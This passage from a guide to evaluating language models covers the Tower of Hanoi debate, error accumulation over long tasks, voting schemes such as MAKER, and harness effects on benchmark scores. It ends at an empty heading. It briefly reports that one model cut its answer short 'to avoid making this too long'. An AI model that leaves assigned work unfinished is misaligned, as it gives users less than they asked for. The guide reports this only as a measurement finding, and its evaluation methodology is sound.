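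Layout can also change the scores of strong models a great deal. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the presentation of competition maths problems in 13 ways, and accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. The size of this gap is a reason to read a sample of the failures before blaming the models' reasoning. For every condition, the evaluator should report how many answers the software couldn't read, and give the score both with those answers counted as wrong and with them left out.

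### Reading a set of scores

The scores below are invented to show how two models might do on the 200 lists, with the same reasoning setting and token limit throughout.

| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 41% | 90% |
| Algorithm named | 78% | 91% |
| Pseudocode | 80% | 88% |
| Worked trace, answer right | 93% | 71% |
| Worked trace, every state right | 91% | 52% |
| One step at a time, using the model's own states | 97% | 96% |
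| Model's own program, simulated in text | 76% | 89% |
| Model's own program, run on a computer | 99% | 99% |
| Pseudocode with "more than 0" | 79% | 86% |
| Pseudocode with "more than 20" | 74% | 35% |

Model A does much better once the prompt names bubble sort. Unclear wording can't explain its lower score on the bare question, because it wrote a correct program from that question almost every time. It could produce a working method but didn't use it when answering in text. Pseudocode adds almost nothing, which suggests that the model could already recall the algorithm well. The worked trace adds another 13 points, and nearly all the right answers come with a fully correct trace. The model probably makes fewer mistakes when it has a good layout for its records. With the changed rule, it scores only 5 points less than with the standard rule in the same wording, so it mostly follows the procedure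 in the prompt.

Model B needs little help with the bare question, and someone who only wants swap counts should choose it. But its score drops from 86% to 35% when the threshold changes from 0 to 20. If most of its wrong answers match standard bubble sort, it is using the algorithm it remembers. The worked trace also lowers its score, and on 19% of the lists it gives the right answer after a faulty trace. It may be counting the out-of-order pairs and writing a trace it doesn't use, or it may be making mistakes that later passes repair. Checking the faulty traces for missed swaps, and changing the count partway through some of the other traces, would help the evaluator decide which explanation is right.

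## Measuring how many steps a model can execute

A model that has the right procedure can still get a long problem wrong, because one bad step often spoils the answer. An evaluator who checks only the answer can't tell whether the model slipped at step 40 or didn't know what to do. In 2025, researchers debated this issue using the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs, with disks stacked on the first in order of size, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In the short standard method, the player moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest to the third peg, then moves the others on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. But the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number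 of moves. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others in *The Illusion of Thinking*. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

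"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, each with and without reasoning, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the attempt a failure. On the smallest puzzles, the models did about as well or better without reasoning. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones every model scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning than on easier puzzles, although they had plenty of tokens left.

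Shojaee and colleagues then put algorithms for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. Since carrying out a method should take less work than finding one, the researchers concluded that the models were bad at following logical steps.

The Tower of Hanoi algorithm is in many textbooks, so the models probably knew it already and gained nothing from seeing it in the prompt. An evaluator would therefore expect an unchanged score if the difficulty lay in carrying out the algorithm. But the prompt didn't make it easy to carry out. The pseudocode is recursive, so anyone following it by hand has to keep track of up to ten unfinished calls, and the answer format listed only the moves, not the positions of the disks. In the 2023 swap-counting experiments, a trace that recorded more of the state worked much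 better than one that recorded less.

The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence. The puzzle's pseudocode tries the possible moves one after another and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have to search for the solution.

The best-known reply was Lawsen's (2025) comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of it. According to the news site The Decoder, Lawsen later said it was a joke filled with errors, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a post in which Lawsen calls it "obvious satire". The first version assumed that models had to write out the complete list of moves at every step, which would have used up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that the models didn't do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. The comment could still contain a good argument, and some of its objections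 are easy to check.

One objection was that the models hit their token limit. At Lawsen's corrected estimate of 10 tokens per move, the solution fits within the limit for 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not for 13 (about 82,000). Eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't explain why models failed there. Lawsen also argued that models stop early because they expect the list to be too long, and one model did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early doesn't produce illegal moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found illegal moves long before the end. The first one typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. The objection does hold for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above 12 disks from their revised version. Early stopping may also explain some failures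 on smaller puzzles. *Lost in Context* (2026) uses Tower of Hanoi prompts to look for "context anxiety", a change in models' behaviour when the context gets long.

Critics also objected, correctly, that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross with a boat that holds three, but the original study marked models wrong for not solving these cases. The revised version leaves them out. However, the models had mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and three pairs can cross in 11 moves.

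Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate. This is good evidence that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out, because the computer running the program makes all 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools because they wanted to test whether the models could do the steps themselves.

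Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each size. To remove output length as a factor, they asked for only a few moves at a time and put the resulting position in a new prompt. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, often moving the disks back and forth legally without making progress.

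So limited output space doesn't explain the failures at eight disks. But splitting the task also changed it, because the model had to work out the next move from a position in the middle of the puzzle, while the textbook method starts from a full stack. The model may have failed in some of these cases because it couldn't find the right move.

On River Crossing, Gemini solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable ones. The largest puzzles were easier than their size suggests because the boat held four, so one pair could ferry the others across one pair at a time, rowing back for the next. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, but they all follow the same pattern. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles, or even across versions of one puzzle.

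The original finding now shows only that several reasoning models from early 2025 couldn't reliably write out a few hundred moves of a puzzle, even though they had the method for solving it. Shojaee and colleagues thought this might point to a fundamental barrier. Lawrence Chan, in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, replied that many previously reported limits of language models had faded as models grew.

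### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before. It gets two steps right with probability p² and H steps right with probability $p^H$. The horizon length is the number of steps at which this falls to a chosen level s:

$p^H = s$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives H ln p = ln s, and so

$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to show how much a small change in p can matter. Rounded to the nearest step, it gives:

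| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Halving the error rate per step doubles the horizon. A model that improves from 99.9% to 99.95% accuracy per step can do tasks twice as long, but the improvement would be hard to detect on a test of 1,000 single steps, where the expected number of mistakes falls only from 1 to 0.5. Sinha and colleagues argue that benchmarks made of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

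The formula also shows how a steady error rate can look like a sudden collapse. Here is what it predicts for a model that gets 99.5% of Tower of Hanoi moves right:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake | Accuracy per move needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 97.79% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% | 99.46% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% | 99.73% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% | 99.86% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% | 99.93% |

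Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the model's chance of success. Within five more disks, the model goes from usually right to almost always wrong, even though its accuracy per move stays the same.

*A model of errors in transformers* argues that this kind of accumulation explains the collapse. It asked models for the first few moves of a ten-disk puzzle, then for progressively more. It also shuffled the labels on the disks so a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy fell along the curve that the paper's model of small random errors predicts. Asking for more moves is a better design than adding disks, because the number of moves changes while the number of disks stays the same.

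But the simple formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that mistakes are independent, and that the model never corrects one. Shojaee and colleagues' results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet don't fit a constant error rate. The model was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but with eight disks it typically made its first mistake around move 40 or 50. If its error rate were constant and its first mistake came that early on average, it would have failed about half of the five-disk puzzles. With 12 disks, it made its first mistake before move 50, earlier than with ten. So individual moves seem to have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

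Shojaee and colleagues tested whether randomness in choosing tokens caused the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks with the randomness turned off, but with it on, the model was right 18.2% of the time at eight disks and failed completely only at nine. The result with randomness off is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model then repeats the same answer to the same prompt, including its mistakes. Since there is only one standard Tower of Hanoi puzzle of each size, each result with randomness off amounts to little more than a single attempt.

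### Errors that breed errors

To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave the model the knowledge it needed in a dictionary and the plan as words to look up. The dictionary contained 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn, they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. For example, if "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57. If the next two are "doubt" at −64 and "cable" at −32, the total drops to −39.

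The first test gave the models one word per turn and didn't let them write out their reasoning. All but the smallest models had almost perfect accuracy on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. The models could look up words and add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they did each task alone, so the errors came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

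The researchers also scored each turn separately, checking whether its total followed correctly from the previous one. This accuracy fell as the task went on, possibly because of earlier mistakes or because the text had become too long. To find out which, they rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. With a completely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors in the history, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A model tends to continue the patterns in its text, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Models with over 200 billion parameters had almost no trouble with a long correct history, but planted errors still lowered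 their accuracy.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. They were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, and the software deleted old reasoning between turns, so they presumably worked out the total from scratch. Prompting ordinary models to think step by step didn't have the same benefit.

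Other remedies were less reliable. Telling models to check their previous total before adding to it helped Gemma3 models at first, but they then filled their context sooner, and Qwen3 models sometimes made new mistakes while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers barely helped. Showing the model only the most recent turns worked better, much as deleting old states had in the 2023 experiments, but it is safe only when the next step doesn't depend on anything older.

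Sinha and colleagues also examined failed runs from three benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools over many turns. They estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures involved something similar, such as an agent repeating an earlier mistake until it ran out of options. These figures are rough because deciding which step was wrong is often a matter of judgement.

In their last experiment, the researchers gave models lists of words and searched for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six words. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

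If mistakes were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about 99.99% accuracy per step and Claude's about 99.95%. At the more common 50% success rate, their horizons would be about 6,800 and 1,300 steps. The exact numbers are uncertain because the researchers made only 20 to 50 attempts with each leading model to save money. A model that succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so its horizon could easily be off by a factor of two. But GPT-5's lead is large enough that it is probably real.

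In this test, a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, whereas each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the position that the last one left. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of small matrices, where the order matters. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but all the models improved substantially with it.

### Longer procedures and harder steps

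Panda and colleagues measured the fall in accuracy, from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95 steps, as an average over 15 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. Each line of the procedure defined a new value from earlier ones, such as "S5 = S4 / S2". When a line could use values from up to seven steps earlier instead of only the most recent ones, accuracy fell by another 24 percentage points on average.

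A model with constant accuracy per step that solved 63% of the five-step problems would solve only about 0.02% of the 95-step problems. The actual figure was 20% because it averages over models and tasks with very different error rates, not because models became more accurate at later steps. Suppose one model is 99.9% accurate per step and another is 80% accurate. Together they would average 66% at 5 steps and 45% at 95 steps, with almost all of the 45% coming from the better model. Evaluators should therefore calculate a separate horizon for each model on each task, and never calculate one from an average over several models or tasks.

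Wrong calculations caused only part of the 43-point fall in accuracy. The share of outputs with a readable answer dropped by about 25 points between the shortest and longest problems, which could account for more than half of the fall. Many models also skipped steps. The prompt may have contributed, since it required every intermediate value but also required the output to contain only the final answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of the best models, often gave the answer without showing any steps.

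The calculations also varied in difficulty. Repeated multiplication produced numbers as large as 10¹⁹⁰, and models scored 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Panda and colleagues tested no commercial frontier models, so their results don't show how many steps the strongest models of 2026 can execute.

The formula can also fail when a few steps are especially hard. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and for Checker Jumping, then asked for one move at a time. Each request contained only the current position, so earlier mistakes couldn't influence the model through the text. This usually worked better than asking for the whole solution. Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had split a task in a similar way to complete a million steps without an error.

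On the Tower of Hanoi, mistakes were rare and fairly evenly spread. In Checker Jumping, the models got most steps right nearly every time but got a few wrong more often than not. OpenAI's o4-mini had these hard steps with 12 or more checkers on each side, and GPT-5.2 had them with 15. The models usually picked the right move but miscopied the board, writing one checker too many or too few in a long row of identical ones. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of these mistakes. The hard steps differed between models, so they weren't just the hardest parts of the puzzle.

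Voting helps only when the model is right more often than it is wrong. If a step is right 90% of the time, a majority of three independent attempts is right 97% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time and the mistakes are always the same, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé got better results with a different method. When the model's first answers disagreed, they had it write out the next eight steps from several nearby positions, then took a vote on the move in question. With 12 checkers on each side, o4-mini solved none of the puzzles one move at a time, 16% with ordinary voting and 56% with this method. They ran o4-mini and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, so both models could probably have done better.

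### Results on the newest models

Later models still lose accuracy on longer tasks, although fewer studies have given them the whole procedure. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi, and reports that accuracy again collapsed past a certain length.

*ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for 3D worlds in which one event has to set off the next. GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Models have to design these worlds as well as make them run, so a low score could come from trouble with either task.

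*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of long tasks for agents, calls long-horizon execution a central bottleneck even for the best models. It stopped each task after three hours to save money, so some failures may only mean that the agent was slow. Its results also show why the number of steps an agent takes is a bad measure of a task's length. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra typically needed 37 steps to reach a solution, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol needed 67 and repeated earlier commands much more often. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the steps a task requires from the steps a run takes, and a horizon should count the required steps, because repeated failures can turn a 20-step task into an 80-step run.

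### Choosing lengths, token limits and scoring

Before testing long runs, the evaluator should run the model's own program and ask the model for one step at a time, which are two conditions from the ladder for swap counting. The single steps should start from positions throughout the sort, including awkward ones such as long rows of equal numbers. If the program works and the single steps are nearly all correct, a failure on a long list is probably an execution failure. If the model keeps getting particular steps wrong, the evaluator should try writing the state differently before testing long runs.

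The supplied procedure should allow only one possible next step at each point, and the evaluator should first solve every problem with an ordinary program to confirm that it has a solution. As far as possible, only the number of steps should vary between problems. Bubble sort on a list of eight numbers takes one to eight passes of seven comparisons each, so the evaluator can vary the run from 7 to 56 steps without lengthening the list. Longer runs need longer lists, and the evaluator should recheck the model's accuracy on single steps at each new list size.

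A sensible test starts with a run length at which the model nearly always succeeds and doubles it until the model nearly always fails. Doubling also tests the formula. A model that succeeds 80% of the time at 100 steps should succeed 64% of the time at 200. If it succeeds only 40% of the time, its steps are becoming less reliable as the run goes on. The evaluator can then restart some runs halfway through from a correct state, with the earlier text removed. If accuracy recovers, the earlier text was causing the extra errors.

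Most attempts should be at lengths near the 50% mark. Even 100 attempts leave the estimate quite uncertain. If half of them succeed at 200 steps, the true success rate is probably between 40% and 60%, which puts the horizon between about 150 and 270 steps.

To set the token limit, the evaluator should write out a correct trace for the longest problem, count its tokens with the model's own tokenizer, and allow several times that number for reasoning. If an attempt still hits the limit, the evaluator should rerun it with a higher one. If the model ends its response before finishing the problem or reaching the limit, the evaluator can ask it to continue.

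The score sheet should record whether each attempt finished correctly, where it made its first mistake, and whether it stopped early, hit the limit or gave an answer that the software couldn't read. These differences can change the result a lot. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a 200-step problem. It finishes 40 without a mistake. In another 35, its first mistake comes at step 100 on average. The other 25 stop at step 120 on average, with no mistakes up to that point.

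If all 60 unfinished or faulty attempts count as failures, the success rate is 40% and the estimated horizon is about 151 steps. If each attempt is instead counted only up to its first mistake or its end, the model made 35 mistakes in 14,500 steps, so the error rate is 0.24% and the estimated horizon is about 287 steps. The higher estimate assumes that the 25 attempts that stopped early without a mistake would have continued as accurately as the others, which may be too generous if the model tends to stop when it has lost its place. The evaluator should report both estimates and have the model continue some of those 25 attempts to see which is closer.

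## Dividing the credit among model, prompt and harness

When people write the procedure and build a harness that passes the model one state at a time, their work accounts for part of a high score. An evaluator can find out how much by varying the prompt, the model and the harness separately and comparing the scores.

### Controls on the prompt's contribution

The simplest control is to compare the inputs that two different queries produce, which should be identical apart from the query itself. A template that adds "this list takes two passes" fails, because someone had to sort the list to know that. The evaluator can measure how much such additions help by deleting the list, keeping the rest of the prompt and asking the model to guess the answer. If the model still beats the guessing baseline, the prompt contains information about the answer. This test won't expose a fixed table of answers,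 such as the swap count for every order of five numbers. Testing on longer lists will, because eight numbers have 40,320 possible orders and no such table would cover them.

The evaluator should also settle on a prompt before seeing the test set. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, each with a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tries them all on 100 lists. If their results vary independently, the best will score about 59% on average, through luck alone. To avoid this, the evaluator can use one set of lists to choose the prompt and report its score on another. Luck can't explain the rise from 27% to 100% in the 2023 swap-counting experiments, but it could easily account for a difference of a few points between two similar prompts.

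Next, the evaluator can give the same prompt to a weaker model. If the weaker model also does nearly perfectly, the prompt has left only easy work, and the result reveals little about what sets the stronger model apart. If only the stronger model succeeds, it is adding something, perhaps by filling gaps in the instructions or keeping better track of a long text. But the weaker model may just have trouble with long prompts, so the evaluator should also give it an easy task with a prompt of the same length.

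Replacing the algorithm in the prompt with a wrong one shows whether the model took its method from the prompt. For example, the evaluator could ask for the number of swaps in a bubble sort but rewrite the trace so that it always stops after the first pass. On the list 3, 2, 1, the faulty procedure makes 2 swaps, while the right answer is 3. If the model answers 2, it followed the prompt, so the prompt writer deserves credit for the method and the model for carrying it out. If it answers 3, it used a method of its own, and the prompt may only have made the task clearer. An answer of 7 would suggest that the faulty trace confused the model, and wouldn't help divide the credit.

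Finally, the model can write the procedure itself. The evaluator describes the problem without showing any test lists and asks for instructions that someone could follow by hand. The evaluator then starts a new conversation containing only those instructions and a list, so the model can't use anything it worked out earlier but didn't write down. If the model does as well as with the human-written trace, it can supply both the method and the execution, and the human prompt writer mainly saved it some work. If it does worse, the evaluator should run the model's instructions as an ordinary program. If the program gives wrong results, the model didn't have a correct method; otherwise, it had one but couldn't lay the work out in a form it could follow. The Codex model of 2023, which could write the code but not follow it, would probably have been in this last group.

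These controls don't always allow the evaluator to divide the credit into percentages. Suppose the scores are as follows:

| | No procedure | Procedure in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10% | 60% |
| Stronger model | 40% | 95% |

The best combination is 85 points above the worst. If we add the procedure first and then switch to the stronger model, the procedure accounts for 50 of those points and the model for 35. In the opposite order, the procedure accounts for 55 and the model for 30, a difference of only 5 points. But if the weaker model had stayed at 10% with the procedure, the procedure's share would be 0 points when added first and 55 when added second. Statisticians call the part of the gain that depends on the combination an interaction, and it belongs to the model and the prompt jointly.

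### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reported a complete solution of the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Its system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training.

The system made a separate request for every move. Each request contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy with two cases:

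- If the previous move didn't move the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the program copied into the following request.

A model that gets 99.9% of the moves right would have almost no chance of getting through a million. The program therefore collected at least three replies for each move and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. If each reply is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all the wrong replies agree with each other, the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

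$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$

For p = 99.9%, this gives:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving all 20 disks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

A modest amount of repetition thus makes an enormous difference, though it took more than three million replies.

The program also discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About one in ten replies longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter ones. Long replies were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average accuracy. It mainly helped at moves where the model tended to repeat the same mistake, which voting can't correct. One move took 18 votes to settle. In some of the wrong replies, the model had mistaken the bottom disk on a peg for the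 top one.

In the published code, the format check rejected any position that didn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, so it caught replies in which the model had lost or duplicated a disk, as well as formatting errors. It didn't check whether a move was legal.

The work was divided like this:

| Part of the work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the strategy and splitting the task into single moves | The researchers |
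| Applying the strategy to a position | The model |
| Writing the new position | The model |
| Carrying the position forward and stopping after the last move | The program |
| Rejecting long replies and those with missing or duplicated disks | The program |
| Choosing between the remaining replies | The program, by counting the model's votes |

The model produced every move, and the program had no independent way to determine the right one. If the program had rejected illegal moves, it would have determined about half the solution, because whenever the smallest disk has just moved, only one move of another disk is legal.

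Meyerson and colleagues distinguish "insight" (finding a strategy) from "execution" and say they tested only execution. Their result shows that the whole system can execute a million steps. It also shows that GPT-4.1 mini alone can apply a two-case rule to a position with very few errors, and that it rarely repeats the same error. Without voting, the model's horizon length would be only about 700 moves.

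The researchers also ran something close to the weaker-model control. Several small models made about as few errors per move as more advanced reasoning models, so this task hardly separates strong models from weak ones when the prompt includes the strategy. The strategy was the one language models most often suggested when they weren't given one. A model could therefore probably have supplied the method too, but the million-step run didn't test this.

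A smaller experiment gave the model more of the work. GPT-4.1 mini had to break multiplication problems into simpler parts, solve the parts and combine the results, with voting at each stage. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. People still designed the stages and the voting, but the way each problem was split up can be credited to the model.

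### How much a harness changes the score

The 2026 studies of harnesses seem to contradict each other. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, published in May, argues that the harness often affects the score at least as much as the model does when the tasks are long and the models are about equally strong. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with one harness and 55.4% with another, a difference of 9.5 points, while the six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other with the first harness. On a smaller programming test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent, a harness built for programming, and 34% with a general-purpose one.

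The paper's explanation is that the harness controls what the model sees at each step and how errors are reported to it. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it may still keep building on a failed step if the harness hides the error message.

*What Does a Harness Buy?*, published in the autumn, found much smaller effects. It ran seven models in three widely used harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness typically changed 13% of the outcomes from pass to fail or the reverse. Rerunning the same model in the same harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of these tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

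Four of the models also attempted the other 447 tasks, which gave twelve comparisons between two harnesses with the same model. In eight of them, the 90% confidence interval for the difference was within 5 points of zero.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, which tested eight models on 54 benchmarks. Each model ran in a shared harness called Terminus-2 and in its developer's own harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. However, the models ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 to the tiny GPT-5-nano, so a large gap between them was almost guaranteed. The result doesn't show that the model matters more than the harness when the models are of similar strength.

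Shi and colleagues also picked out 82 especially hard tasks and ran newer models on them. GPT-5.5 solved 23 (28.0%) with OpenAI's Codex and 16 (19.5%) with Terminus-2. Kimi K2.6 did slightly better with Terminus-2, solving 7 (8.5%) compared with 5 (6.1%) in Claude Code. Time limits caused part of the gap between harnesses, since attempts on the same tasks timed out 42% of the time with Terminus-2 and 26% with the others. Some of Terminus-2's failures also occurred because it lacks built-in tools for images and the web.

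Elaborate harnesses may also matter less as models improve, at least for fixing bugs. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared published scores on SWE-bench Verified. The OpenHands harness beat the much simpler mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 points with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. In their own tests on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 points, or only eight tasks, with Qwen3.7-Max. With DeepSeek's models, the lead was largest in the middle of the range, perhaps because the weakest model couldn't make use of a complex harness and the strongest didn't need one.

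The pattern changed when the models had to write whole programs from scratch. Only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode, which raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9% to 51.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that models may have been trained specifically to fix bugs, so a harness adds less on that task. When they tested parts of a harness separately with Qwen3.7-Max, helper agents designed for the task raised its score by 5.9 points. Summarizing its earlier text lowered the score by 4.9 points, probably because the summaries left out requirements it still needed.

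### Reruns, adapters and interactions

Some of the reported harness effects are probably chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites work by Bjarnason and colleagues in which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points, with a standard deviation of at least 1.5 points. With that much variation, if five equally good harnesses were run once each, the best would beat the worst by about 3.5 points on average. In the paper's own first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set of tasks, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. The second run alone would have suggested a harness effect, because OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points.

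The number of tasks also affects how small a difference an evaluation can detect. With 45 tasks, a real difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time, while with 445 tasks, a difference of 5 points would be significant about four times in five. Chance can't explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's drop from 68% to 34%, but it could explain many of the gains of two or three points that developers advertise.

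Other gaps come from bad adapters. An adapter is the code that connects a harness to a benchmark, and a bad one can make a good harness score poorly, as in the comparison where a full adapter raised a score from 19.1% to 73.4%. Shi and colleagues checked their adapters by comparing the scores of the same model and agent on the original benchmark and on their adapted version.

A setting inside the harness can have a similar effect. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger task set. OpenCode ended 34 attempts because the model's reply hit a length limit, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code instead prompts the model to continue. On the tasks where replies had hit the limit, raising it increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, although chance could still account for that rise. Someone choosing a product should count this as a weakness of OpenCode,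 but an evaluator measuring what the model can do should raise the limit and run the test again.

Real harness effects can also cancel out in an average. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, the opposite of its result with Qwen3.8-27B. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, separate such effects by writing the score of model m in harness h on run σ as

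$\bar{y}_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$

Here μ is the overall average, α is the effect of the model, β is the effect of the harness, γ is the interaction between them, and ε is the variation from run to run. Suppose model A scores 50% in one harness and 60% in another, while model B scores 60% and 50%. Both models average 55%, and so do both harnesses, so α and β are zero. Yet each model scores 10 points higher in its better harness, entirely because of the interaction.

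To estimate all these terms, an evaluator has to run every model in every harness more than once. Wang and colleagues did this with five models, five harnesses and 107 medical tasks, running each combination three times. The harness and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. They attributed the interaction to the harness, but it involves the model just as much. The harnesses also usually differed more in how often the agent answered at all than in how good the answers were on questions answered in both, and a missing answer is a poor measure of the model's medical knowledge.

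Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested whether four models would follow a bank's rules in five harnesses. Averaged over the models, the best and worst harnesses were 4.8 points apart, but for Qwen3.8-flash-next the gap was 11.5 points. That model ranked first when a second copy of it reviewed each action, and last when it had to search for the rules instead of having them in its prompt. The exact ranks are uncertain because neighbouring scores were close and the test for an interaction between model and harness fell just short of statistical significance.

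None of the five harnesses fixed the models' trouble with dates. For example, the models had to count days to decide whether a customer was still within the 14 days allowed for withdrawing from a loan after signing it. They got these cases right about two-thirds of the time, and the reviewer didn't help, presumably because it made the same mistakes. A date calculator would probably have raised the score, but the calculator would have supplied the skill the models lacked.

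The conflicting studies therefore mostly address different questions. When models differ greatly in strength, the choice of model matters far more than the choice between reasonable harnesses. A difference of a few points between models of similar strength may come from chance, a faulty connection or a harness that suits one of them better. An evaluator who finds such a difference should repeat the run, then check whether the difference appears with other models, before attributing it to the model, prompt or harness.

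### A success that doesn't count

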